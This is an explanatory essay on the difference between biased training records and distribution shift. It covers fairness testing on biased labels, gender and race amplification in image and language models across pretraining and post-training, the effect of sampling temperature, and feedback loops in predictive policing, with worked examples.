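A test can also rank models in the wrong order. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used data on 856 school students that included both the students' actual results and people's guesses about those results. They trained models on the guesses. Models that treated groups more equally were less accurate when tested against other guesses, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that did better on the first test did worse on the second. The dataset is small and the actual results may also be biased, but few real datasets allow this comparison.

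### What each problem requires

To detect shift, a developer needs a sample of the data the model receives in use. Inputs alone can reveal covariate shift, and they are often easy to collect. Detecting concept shift usually also requires labels, which may arrive months later, for example when borrowers repay or default.

To detect a gap, the developer needs an independent measure of the world, such as a victim survey or the students' actual results. The measure has to cover the same period as the training data, but it doesn't require data from the model's use. A good survey from the training year would reveal the gap before anyone deployed the model.

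A method can track changes in bias without measuring bias itself. In *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) measure the correlation between labels and group membership, such as between getting a loan and being a man. They call any change in this correlation between training and deployment a "correlation shift", and detect it by comparing the training data with a small sample of labels and groups from deployment. If a bank has always refused good applicants from one group and still does, the correlation shift is zero. If the correlation falls, the sample alone can't show whether the bank has become fairer or the applicants have changed.

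### When researchers describe the gap as a shift

Many researchers use "distribution shift" more broadly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists selection bias as one of three main causes of shift, alongside label shift and misleading correlations that hold only in the training data. It defines selection bias as a training set that doesn't accurately represent the "target population". Its formula for bias that affects individual examples is the same as the formula for covariate shift. One of its examples is an image classifier that learns from photographs and then has to recognise objects in paintings. That is clearly a shift, but it needn't involve a gap, because the training set may describe photographs perfectly well.

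Dombrowski and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if its distribution matches the real world's, and define shift as a difference between training and deployment. They link bias to shift by naming biased selection as one of the two most important reasons for shift, along with change over time. This link is reasonable, since a model trained on an unrepresentative sample is often used on a wider range of people than the sample represents.

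Other researchers treat the biased record as the training set and an unbiased version of it as the test set. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, created the biased training set by deleting members of a disadvantaged group or changing their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and left the test data alone. They tested 110 variations, with different combinations and amounts of these changes. An ordinary model trained on the original data was often both more accurate and fairer than models trained with fairness methods on the altered data.

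They describe the deletions as a shift. If *β* is the share of a group's examples that remain, the training data contain *β* times as many of that group's examples as the test data. In the burglary example, the record keeps B's burglaries at half the rate it keeps A's, so *β* = 1/2.

This set-up is useful because the researchers know exactly what they removed. But the test data are unbiased only in the sense that nobody added more bias to them. One of the datasets, COMPAS, already uses arrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

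### Testing against labels without the bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan helped make the case for testing on unbiased labels in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They objected that researchers often acknowledge biased labels when they design a fair model but forget about them when they test it. They also pointed out that a developer may have biased inputs, biased labels, both or neither, yet most studies draw their conclusions as if neither were biased.

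Nobody has the true labels for real datasets, so Wick and colleagues simulated data with known true labels, including a version based on COMPAS. Models that selected members of two groups at more similar rates were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the true ones. The apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy therefore came from testing on biased labels.

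An invented example shows how this happens and why equal rates are not enough. Groups G and H each have 100 job applicants, 50 of them qualified, but the record wrongly lists 20 of H's qualified applicants as unqualified.

| What the model does | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the record, selecting 50 from G and 30 from H | 100% | 90% |
| Also selects the 20 whom the record lists wrongly | 90% | 100% |
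| Also selects 20 of H's rejected applicants at random | 90% | 86% |

Both corrected models select 50 people from each group and score 90% on the recorded labels, so a held-out test can't show which is better. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the software that used medical cost in place of need. Balancing the groups isn't enough, because a developer who changes the wrong patients' labels may move the model further from the truth.

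Wick and colleagues explicitly assume that the true labels don't differ between the groups, and their result depends on this. They accept that their conclusions don't apply where the groups do differ. Favier and colleagues similarly assume that the dataset distorts an underlying "fair world." In the medical example, the fair world is the real world, *W*, because each patient's health is a fact. But if someone simply assumes that two groups would be equally qualified in a fair society, the fair world may be *V*, the world that person wants. The formulas for the shift would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether the developer is correcting an error or pursuing a goal.

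Favier and colleagues also give a formula for selection bias that shows how strongly it can distort labels. If people enter the data at a rate that depends only on their group and label, then

odds in the data = *δ* × odds in the fair world

where *δ* is the rate at which people with the label enter the data, divided by the rate for people in the same group without it. They suggest that this kind of bias may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily. Suppose 2% of parents in every group commit fraud, odds of 1 to 49, and that tips make fraud by foreign parents three times as likely to enter the data as honest claims by foreign parents. Their odds in the data would be 3 to 49, an apparent fraud rate of 5.8%.

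### When the two descriptions coincide

The gap and the shift are the same size whenever the data in use match the world, because if *U* = *W*, the distance from *T* to *U* equals the distance from *T* to *W*. This can happen when a model learns from a partial record and then makes decisions about everyone. For example, if the bank whose loan officer chose 50 of 200 applicants lent to all 200, the repayment rate would fall from 90% to 60%. The gap and the shift would both be 0.3, and the bank would discover them through the defaults.

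The police never get such a correction, because unreported burglaries don't appear in next year's record either. The data in use come from the same recording process as before. The medical software is a mixed case. It scored real patients, so its inputs came from the world, but the labels that arrived a year later were again costs.

Describing the gap as a shift is useful because some of the same mathematics applies. A standard method for covariate shift, which Liu and colleagues describe, weights each training example by how common its type is in use relative to training, *U*(*x*) / *T*(*x*). Replacing *U* with *W* gives weights of 0.75 for burglaries in A and 1.5 for those in B, which turn counts of 80 and 40 into 60 and 60. A developer can estimate *U* from recent data, but estimating *W* requires a survey. Calling both problems "shift" makes it easy to assume that more data from deployment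 will solve either one. It is clearer to use "shift" only for differences between training and use, and to state when the "test distribution" is one that nobody can sample.

### Causes of bias in medical images

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) go further and propose turning any fairness problem into a shift problem. They describe three ways groups of patients can differ in the data used to train software that diagnoses diseases from scans. A difference can be unfair, or it can be legitimate, in which case the model should use it.

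| Type of difference | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists affects how often skin disease appears among patients of each race |
| Presentation: what the disease looks like | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
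| Annotation: how people or software label it | Doctors consider a patient's age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in one language than in another |

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) expresses these types in formulas. If *z* is the patient's actual condition, *y* the recorded diagnosis and *x* the scan, the types are differences between groups in *P*(*y*), *P*(*x* | *y*) and *P*(*y* | *z*). The first two look like the formulas for shift, but they compare two groups of patients within one dataset. If a dataset accurately records that Alzheimer's is more common in older people, and a hospital uses a model trained on it for similar patients, *P*(*y*) differs between age groups but there is no gap and no shift.

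Jones and colleagues argue that the data alone can't separate the legitimate example in each row from the unfair one. A dataset may show that a disease is more common in one group, but not whether the cause is biology or access to a clinic. So no method for removing bias can work in every case. A method that hides patients' ages might help where age affects only the quality of the labels, but it would discard useful information about Alzheimer's.

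To decide which differences are unfair, they suggest imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the difference would still exist there. A fair model is then one that would perform perfectly on data from that hospital, which may be hypothetical. This helps make assumptions explicit. However, their checklist also includes the question of whether a difference is "expected to be preserved in deployment". If a hospital has always under-diagnosed women and will continue to do so, the literal answer is yes, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model should learn the pattern. The advice works only if the developer answers this question for the imagined hospital.

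Jones and colleagues warn that biased annotation makes test results hard to interpret because no reliable ground truth exists, and that someone may have to relabel the scans. Jones and Glocker measured the effect of this bias by creating it themselves. For each of 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic, they marked a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original ones, testing both on the original labels.

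The damage depended on how easily software could identify the group from the image, which Jones and Glocker scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification. Where the score was below 0.9, as for sex in photographs of the retina (0.64), the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where the score was high, as for sex in chest X-rays (0.98 or more), accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group and hardly changed for the other. They explain that a model that can't identify the group has to apply the same rule to everyone, so the correct labels in the other group largely make up for the wrong ones. A test on the damaged labels couldn't have measured the loss of accuracy, since it would have counted some correct diagnoses as mistakes.

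### A hospital with both problems

Distribution shift and missing outcomes often occur together. For example, a hospital may want to use a model from another hospital, where patients are younger and doctors ordered the relevant laboratory test for only some of them. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) present a method for estimating how the model will perform at the new hospital before anyone uses it there. The method needs records of all patients at the old hospital, test results for some of them, and the characteristics of patients at the new hospital, but no outcomes from the new hospital.

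Let *S*(*x*) be the share of the old hospital's patients with characteristics *x*, and *U*(*x*) their share at the new one. Let *π*(*x*) be the chance that doctors at the old hospital test such a patient. Let *D* be 1 for a patient they tested and 0 otherwise, and let *L* be the model's error on that patient. The expected error at the new hospital is the average, over all the old hospital's patients, of

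[ *U*(*x*) / *S*(*x*) ] × [ *D* / *π*(*x*) ] × *L*

The ratio *U*(*x*) / *S*(*x*) gives more weight to the kinds of patients who are more common at the new hospital. Dividing by *π*(*x*) lets each tested patient also represent similar patients whom nobody tested.

Suppose 80% of patients at the old hospital are young and 20% are old, while 40% of patients at the new hospital are young and 60% are old. Doctors at the old hospital test half of the young patients and a quarter of the old patients. The model errs on 10% of young patients and 30% of old patients. Each tested young patient gets a weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and each tested old patient gets a weight of 3 × 4 = 12.

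| What the developer corrects for | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| Untested patients only | 14% |
| Different patients at the new hospital only | 19% |
| Both | 22% |

The right answer is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. With real data, the developer has to estimate the weights, and small mistakes in large weights can make the result badly wrong. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weighting with a second model that predicts the error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either part.

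They tried the method on American intensive care records, with one hospital as the source and three with different patients as the targets. When they simulated outcomes and missing tests, so the right answer was known, their method had the least bias at all three targets. Its typical error was among the lowest, though methods that correct for only one problem sometimes matched it. They then used real laboratory results for four complications. For a hormone that signals heart strain, correcting only for untested patients gave significantly lower error estimates than their method at two hospitals. Nobody knows which estimates were right, because many patients never had the test.

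The method makes two assumptions that the data can't confirm. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must have the same outcomes on average whether or not doctors test them, and those characteristics must predict outcomes equally well at both hospitals. The loan officer who knew which applicants had steady jobs but didn't record it would break the first assumption. When Ulichney and Coston broke either assumption in simulations, every method they compared became biased.

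The method can't recover the missing burglaries either, because it needs a row for each patient without a test result, and an unreported burglary leaves no row. It also treats the test results as correct, so it wouldn't help with oximeters that read too high on dark skin.

### An old census and photographs from other countries

Suppose a census in 2010 counted everyone correctly, and a developer uses it in 2026. The data matched the world when they were recorded, so they have no gap, but they have a shift because people have since moved, aged and died. The census is wrong about today's world, and Dombrowski and colleagues' definition of an unbiased dataset includes no date, so on one reading the census has become biased. Including the date in the definition is still useful because it separates errors that need different remedies. A new census by the same method would correct the shift, but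 another year of police records collected in the same way would not close the gap between those records and actual crime.

The widely used Adult dataset records whether Americans in a 1994 survey earned more than $50,000. Prices have more than doubled since then, so someone with the same job, age and education is now much more likely to earn more than $50,000. This is concept shift, and it would exist even if every answer in the survey had been correct. Roh and colleagues cite later work, based on newer census data, that suggests the amount of bias in such datasets also changes over time.

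Whether ImageNet shows a gap between the world and its record or a distribution shift depends on what someone wants the dataset to represent. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that the images in ImageNet and Open Images, another large collection, came mostly from North America and Europe. A classifier trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms less consistently in photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in those from the United States and Australia.

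About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. If the collection should represent the world's population, and one counts only "United States" and "elsewhere", its gap is 0.41 wherever anyone uses it. The shift depends on the use:

| Where people use the model | Share of American photographs in use | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, in proportion to population | 4% | 0.41 |
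| Only in the United States | 100% | 0.55 |
| Only outside the United States | 0% | 0.45 |

The gap and the distribution shift are equal only when a model is used worldwide. A collection with pictures from each country in proportion to its population would have no gap. But if people used the resulting model only in Ethiopia, which has less than 2% of the world's population, nearly all the training pictures would come from other countries.

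A comparison of country shares also misses part of the problem. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested commercial systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems did worse on items from poorer households, mainly because the items looked different (dish soap, for example) or appeared in unfamiliar settings (a toothbrush outside a bathroom). In the notation for shift, this difference in appearance and setting is *T*(*x* | *y*) ≠ *U*(*x* | *y*). Labels can also differ, since what Americans call a soccer ball is a football in Britain. No survey of the world could settle which label is correct, so a developer has to choose whose usage the model should follow. Both studies tested systems much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how such failures arise than of how large they are now.

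## What trained models do with the gap

If women are a fifth of the engineers in a collection of photographs, an image generator trained on it might show women in a fifth of its pictures of engineers, in fewer, or in more than half. To find out whether a model copies, enlarges, shrinks or reverses the imbalance in its data, researchers have to compare the world, the training data and the output. Most audits compare the output only with the world, because few companies publish their training data.

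### Why the comparison needs all three

Let *M* be the distribution in a model's output. For any category *x*,

*M*(*x*) − *W*(*x*) = [ *M*(*x*) − *T*(*x*) ] + [ *T*(*x*) − *W*(*x*) ]

The first bracket is the change the model made, and the second is the gap in its training data. In the invented cases below, the output always shows 20% women.

| Women in the world | Women in the training data | Women in the output | What the model did |
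|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | Copied a gap |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | Added an error that the data did not have |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | Shrank a gap |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | Cancelled a gap |

An auditor without access to the training data could not tell the first three cases apart. Yet better data would help in the first and third, and probably do little in the second.

Researchers usually say that a model amplifies a bias if its output is further from an even split than its data. With *M* and *T* as percentages of women,

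amplification = |*M* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

If women are 25% of the engineers in the data and 10% in the output, their share moves from 25 to 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. The formula misses reversals, since a change from 30% to 70% scores zero. It also doesn't compare the output with the real workforce. If only 10% of real engineers were women, the output would match the workforce and still score 15 points, though matching the workforce may or may not be the right target.

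The earliest evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan and colleagues reported that how strongly an occupation's name was linked to female words correlated with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared embeddings of text from different decades in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018) and found that they followed changes in the census. These correlations could not show whether the embeddings overstated or understated women's share overall. An embedding is also close to a summary of its training text, so it shows little about what a model does when it writes.

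### Prompts that differ from captions

Training by itself pushes a model to copy its data. As in the burglary example, a language model's average error is smallest when its probabilities match the shares in its training data, so a perfectly trained model that chose at random with these probabilities would reproduce those shares. Image generators use a different formula but also learn to imitate their training pictures. The relevant shares are those among examples that resemble the prompt, which can differ from the shares in the whole dataset.

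Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with pictures from LAION, its public training collection, for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to classify the sex of the faces in both sets. Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the imbalances between men and women in the training pictures by an average of 12.6 percentage points.

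Much of this came from reporting bias in the captions. People tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. The training captions did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics. If 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, about 6 of the 20 women and 56 of the 80 men would have captions that don't mention sex. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles these 62 captions, and only 10% of them describe women. A generator that copied its data perfectly would therefore draw women 10% of the time and appear to have halved their share.

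The researchers repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts.

| Training pictures used in the comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that do not mention sex | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.4 |

Using the training captions as prompts instead reduced amplification to 0.7 points. Many of those captions state the person's sex, so a fairer figure is the 2.05 points for captions that don't. By either figure, most of the 12.6 points came from a poor comparison. Some amplification remained, especially for prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", which still showed 8.7 points after both adjustments. These averages exclude occupations in which the majority changed from one sex to the other.

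A similar problem may affect comparisons of text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared US labour figures, a training corpus called Dolma, and the output of OLMo 7B, an open language model older than OLMo 3. For each of 220 occupations, they searched a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "uncle". Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations, and women's share was mostly lower than in the American workforce.

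The base model, the version before any post-training, widened the gap in its data by writing about women even less often. Their share was 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma on average, and 15.7 points lower for jobs in farming, fishing and forestry. It was slightly higher only for cleaning jobs.

Part of the 8.5 points may come from the method. Prompts such as "On a typical day, the plumber" contain no gendered words, but sentences in the corpus can include phrases like "female plumber". Thaler and colleagues also discarded any response with both male and female words, but describe no such rule for the corpus. If a sentence about an engineer and his wife counted once for each sex, it would have pulled the corpus figure towards an even split and made the model look more extreme. Thaler and colleagues didn't repeat the test with matched sentences, so it is unclear how much amplification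 would remain.

### What post-training changes

Thaler and colleagues also tested two later versions of the model. Developers had trained one on example instructions with good answers (fine-tuning), and had then trained the other further on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training).

| | Women's share compared with Dolma (points) | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
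| Dolma corpus | | 0.25 |
| Base model | −8.5 | 0.35 |
| After fine-tuning | +10.5 | 0.21 |
| After preference training | +27.1 | 0.25 |

The corpus and the final model are equally far from an even split between men and women, but the gender mix by occupation differs greatly between them. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19% in the corpus, 12% in the base model's output and 70% in the final model's. In installation and repair, the final model raised women's share by only 7 points.

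In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed OLMo 3 through these stages and one more, in which a model practises tasks whose answers software can check. They generated 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, from carpenter to nurse. Half the prompts gave the person's sex. The other half left it to the model, and software then judged the character's sex. On the narratives where the prompt gave the sex, this software was right 90.5% of the time.

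The table gives the odds that a character was a woman at each stage, relative to the base model. The last column converts these odds into the share of characters who would be women in a hypothetical occupation where the base model wrote about women 30% of the time.

| Stage | Odds relative to the base model | 95% range | Example: share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | | 30% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 50% |
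| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 54% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 57% |

All three later versions clearly wrote about women more often than the base model did. The further increase from 2.31 to 3.14 is much less certain, because the ranges overlap heavily. The first increase, to 2.31, combines the effects of training and a new prompt. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a story to continue, because base models don't reliably follow instructions, but they instructed the later versions to write a story.

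The proportions in the fine-tuning data do not explain the jump. Its 2.1 million examples contain 7.7% more female words than male ones, a ratio of about 1.08 in the table's units, far below 2.31. Most of the examples that mention the 15 occupations concern men, so a model that copied them would have written about men more often, but this model moved in the opposite direction. Gadhia and colleagues measured only the fine-tuning data, however, and the far larger pretraining corpus and the preference data could have contributed to what the model wrote.

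OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to 2025 US labour figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Even its base model did so in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. The older OLMo's base model underrepresented women. The two models learned from different data, but the prompts also differed greatly. Those in the newer study asked for a personal story and told the model to fill in details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

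Post-training raised the share of characters who were women but did not remove the differences between occupations. Across all stages, the odds that a character was a woman were more than 1,000 times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

Preference training could push a model beyond the proportions in its data because it teaches the difference between better and worse answers. In the preference data for the older OLMo, male words outnumbered female ones in both, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. The model learns to make the better answers more likely than the worse ones, which here favors fewer male words relative to female ones. Nothing in the comparison stops this shift at an even split, though the method does limit how far the model moves from its earlier version. Thaler and colleagues think the pairs may have raised women's share in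 this way, but they didn't train a version without the imbalance to check.

Post-training can also affect the portrayal of men and women differently, which counting how often each appears would not show. When the prompt gave the person's sex, OLMo 3's stories about men became more varied in content at every later stage, by 0.7 to 1 standard deviations. Stories about women became slightly more varied after fine-tuning, by 0.27 standard deviations, but the change was no longer statistically significant at the last two stages.

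### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model can have accurate probabilities and still produce lopsided output if it favours its likeliest answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, *τ*. For a choice between two answers, the first of which has probability *q*, the model gives the first answer with probability

*q*^(1/*τ*) / [ *q*^(1/*τ*) + (1 − *q*)^(1/*τ*) ]

Sampling at a low temperature can turn a moderate majority in the training data into near unanimity in a model's output, even without any mistake in training. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model matches the data by assigning one of them a probability of 70%. The model will produce that answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5, and 99% at 0.2.

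Temperature made little difference to the older OLMo, but Thaler and colleagues tried only temperatures of 0.7 and 1, plus two other ways of limiting unlikely words. Gadhia and colleagues went down to 0.2, and estimated that the odds of a female character were about 40% as high at a temperature of 1 as at 0.2.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most uniform output. The audit asked four commercial models, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. In the typical occupation, one sex accounted for 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini.

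This resembles the output of a model that always gives its most likely answer. It happened partly because the researchers requested each profile separately, so the model could not balance one against the next. But they used the default temperatures, which normally leave some randomness, so the models' probabilities were probably already close to 0 or 1, perhaps because of post-training.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most profiles had the sex that is in the minority in the actual workforce. Women were the majority in 20 of these. They are 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the labour figures. Choosing the most likely answer can't explain these reversals unless the training data were already reversed. The researchers suggest that developers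 overcorrected some occupations when they tried to increase diversity. That is plausible, but the study has no training data for any of the models, so the reversals could have begun in that data.

The models also changed the racial make-up of many occupations. White workers' share was 31 percentage points below the official figures on average and Black workers' share was 9 points below, while Hispanic and Asian workers' shares were too high. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Some of the shortfall of white workers arises because the official figures count a worker who is both white and Hispanic under both headings, while the models gave fewer than 1% of people more than one label.

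The same models understated the difference in pay between men and women. In the occupations the researchers could compare, American men typically earn $7,592 a year more than women, but the typical difference was zero in three of the four models.

### Direct questions and invented characters

A model can seem to match the world on one task but not on another. Kazemi and colleagues also asked eight language models the questions from their four-country survey, then had them write scripts and other media about someone doing each of the same 22 kinds of work. The scores again run from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

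When asked directly, the five general-purpose models agreed well with the people surveyed (average correlation 0.81). When the eight models invented characters, their scores moved towards men by an average of 0.72 on a scale that spans four points. This shift depends on the software used to score the direct answers, and with three alternatives it was between 0.42 and 0.58.

The change was greatest for work that people associate with women. For playing with children, the average score fell from +1.31 to −0.52. Scores rose for some work associated with men, such as legislators, whose score went from −1.44 to −0.66. Overall, men moved into roles that the models assigned to women in their direct answers, and some women moved into roles assigned to men.

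The shift also depended on the language of the prompt. It was 1.36 in Hindi, 1.27 in Yoruba and 0.64 in Swahili, but smaller and not statistically significant in Hausa. It was also not significant when English prompts asked for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the effect.

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned from films and television, in which about 75% of characters are men. A rough conversion of the scores puts men's share at 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the generated media. A model that writes scripts in the style of existing ones would probably shift toward men in this way. The same model might also learn who does a job from surveys and news articles, and use them to answer factual questions. The relevant *T* would then differ between the two tasks even though the model is the same.

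However, the film figure is only a stand-in for the training data. The study didn't measure how much of the data consists of scripts, or what share of the characters in those scripts are men.

UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, provides some direct evidence that the data matter. It was trained partly on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. Its characters shifted towards women by 0.26, at the edge of statistical significance, while those of the other five models tested in Swahili all shifted towards men. This result fits the explanation well, but it comes from a single model, whose developers may have changed other things too.

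### Hospital notes that do not mention race

Comparing a model with its training data can mislead if the measurements are of different things. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) studied a model trained to fill in missing words in notes from one American hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" before "patient" in 98 sentences from the notes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to words such as "agitated" and "refused" with those it assigned for a white man. A separate count showed how often each word appeared in notes about patients of each race.

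The model's associations often contradicted those in the notes. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 statistically significant results contradicted the notes, and concludes that the bias came mostly from the model.

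The paper's tables list only 17 of these results. Of these, 16 can be checked against the published word counts, and 13 contradict the notes, so the pattern doesn't depend on the unlisted results. But some of the counts appear tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as you would expect from a sample of about 2,100 words. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of about 2,400 words, in which "agitated" occurred once. For Black and white patients, the rates for "agitated" (4.6 and 4.4) and "agreed" (5.4 and 5.2) are almost the same, so a difference in the model hardly contradicts those rates.

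A more basic problem is that Soetan took patients' race from the hospital's database, while the model's training data included the notes but not the database. If a note about a Black patient doesn't mention race, the model can't learn from it that "refused" goes with "Black". The right comparison would use only sentences or notes that state the patient's race. Developers also trained the model on books and Wikipedia before the hospital notes, and some of its associations may come from there. The audit shows that the model doesn't reproduce the word rates in patients' notes, but it doesn't show that the model created the differences.

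### Working back from output to data

Researchers have isolated prompt wording more clearly than any other possible cause. Seshadri and colleagues kept the same generator and changed only the captions or prompts, and most of the amplification disappeared. Temperature is also easy to isolate by running the same model at several settings. The evidence on post-training is weaker because both OLMo studies changed the prompt between the base model and the later versions, and neither trained a new version on different data. None of these studies varied the training objective. A stronger test would be to train one model twice, on data that differ only in one respect, such as the share of women among engineers, and give both versions the same prompts.

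Without such tests or the training data themselves, a model's output is a poor guide to what it learned from. In the output of the final version of the older OLMo, women held about 70% of architecture and engineering roles, but their share in the training corpus was about 19%. The résumés in which ChatGPT made women younger than men are similarly uncertain evidence of what was in its training data.

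Even-handed output doesn't show that a model learned from balanced data. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identifies a pattern of activity in three open models that distinguishes self-described experts from self-described beginners. Strengthening this pattern made the models' answers harder to read, which suggests that the models use it to set how technical their answers are.

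The researchers then added details such as "I'm a woman" to questions about 20 professions. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with the user's sex or race, but the internal pattern did. In the smallest model, the pattern was stronger for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The paper is inconsistent about whether the differences by sex and race are statistically significant. The result for income is firmer because the reading level also changed with income. Changing the strength of the same pattern also changed how often the models recommended hiring a job applicant, so an association that barely affects one kind of answer could still affect another.

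## When a system's output enters the next record

People act on a model's output, and their actions can decide what goes into the next record. Predictive policing is the best-studied case. Software forecasts where crime will happen, and the police send patrols there. The loop has four steps:

1. A police force trains a model on its past crime records.
2. It sends patrols to the places where the model predicts the most crime.
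3. Officers on patrol come across offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and log them.
4. The force adds these entries to the record and trains the next model on it.

In the burglary example, the chance that a crime entered the record depended only on the residents. Here it also depends on the previous model, so an early error can persist or grow even if the police collect new data every day.

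### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this loop in drug crime in Oakland, California. No survey measures drug use street by street, so they built a synthetic population with the city's demographic make-up and estimated where drug users lived from a 2011 national health survey. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in the areas outside them.

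Lum and Isaac then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. This first run contained no loop, because the simulated patrols couldn't change the record. In a second run, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted places and the rate elsewhere then kept growing.

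The 20% is an assumption, so the second run shows only what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime. The reference is also imperfect, because the survey estimates show where users live and the police data show where officers caught people. But neither problem could plausibly produce a 200-fold difference. The Markup (2021) adds that the study ran the company's algorithm on Oakland's drug data and did not use actual PredPol predictions.

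### Two districts in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with a model simple enough to work through by hand. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

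Suppose A and B have equal crime, but the urn starts with two balls for A and one for B, the same ratio as in the burglary record. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the officer finds a crime on every visit. (If crimes were harder to find, the same thing would happen more slowly.)

On the first day the officer goes to A with probability 2/3, making the record 3 to 1, or to B with probability 1/3, making it 2 to 2. From 3 to 1, the chance of visiting A next is 3/4, and from 2 to 2 it is 1/2. The second day therefore ends at

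- 4 to 1 with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2
- 3 to 2 with probability 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- 2 to 3 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The third day works the same way:

| Record after three days (A to B) | Probability | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 to 2 | 30% | 67% |
| 3 to 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 to 4 | 10% | 33% |

The average record is now 4 to 2. The difference between the districts has doubled from one recorded crime to two, although they have the same amount of crime. A's average share is still two thirds, because A gets two thirds of the patrols and so two thirds of the discoveries. The average share doesn't move towards one half, because the officer learns nothing about a district on days spent in the other one.

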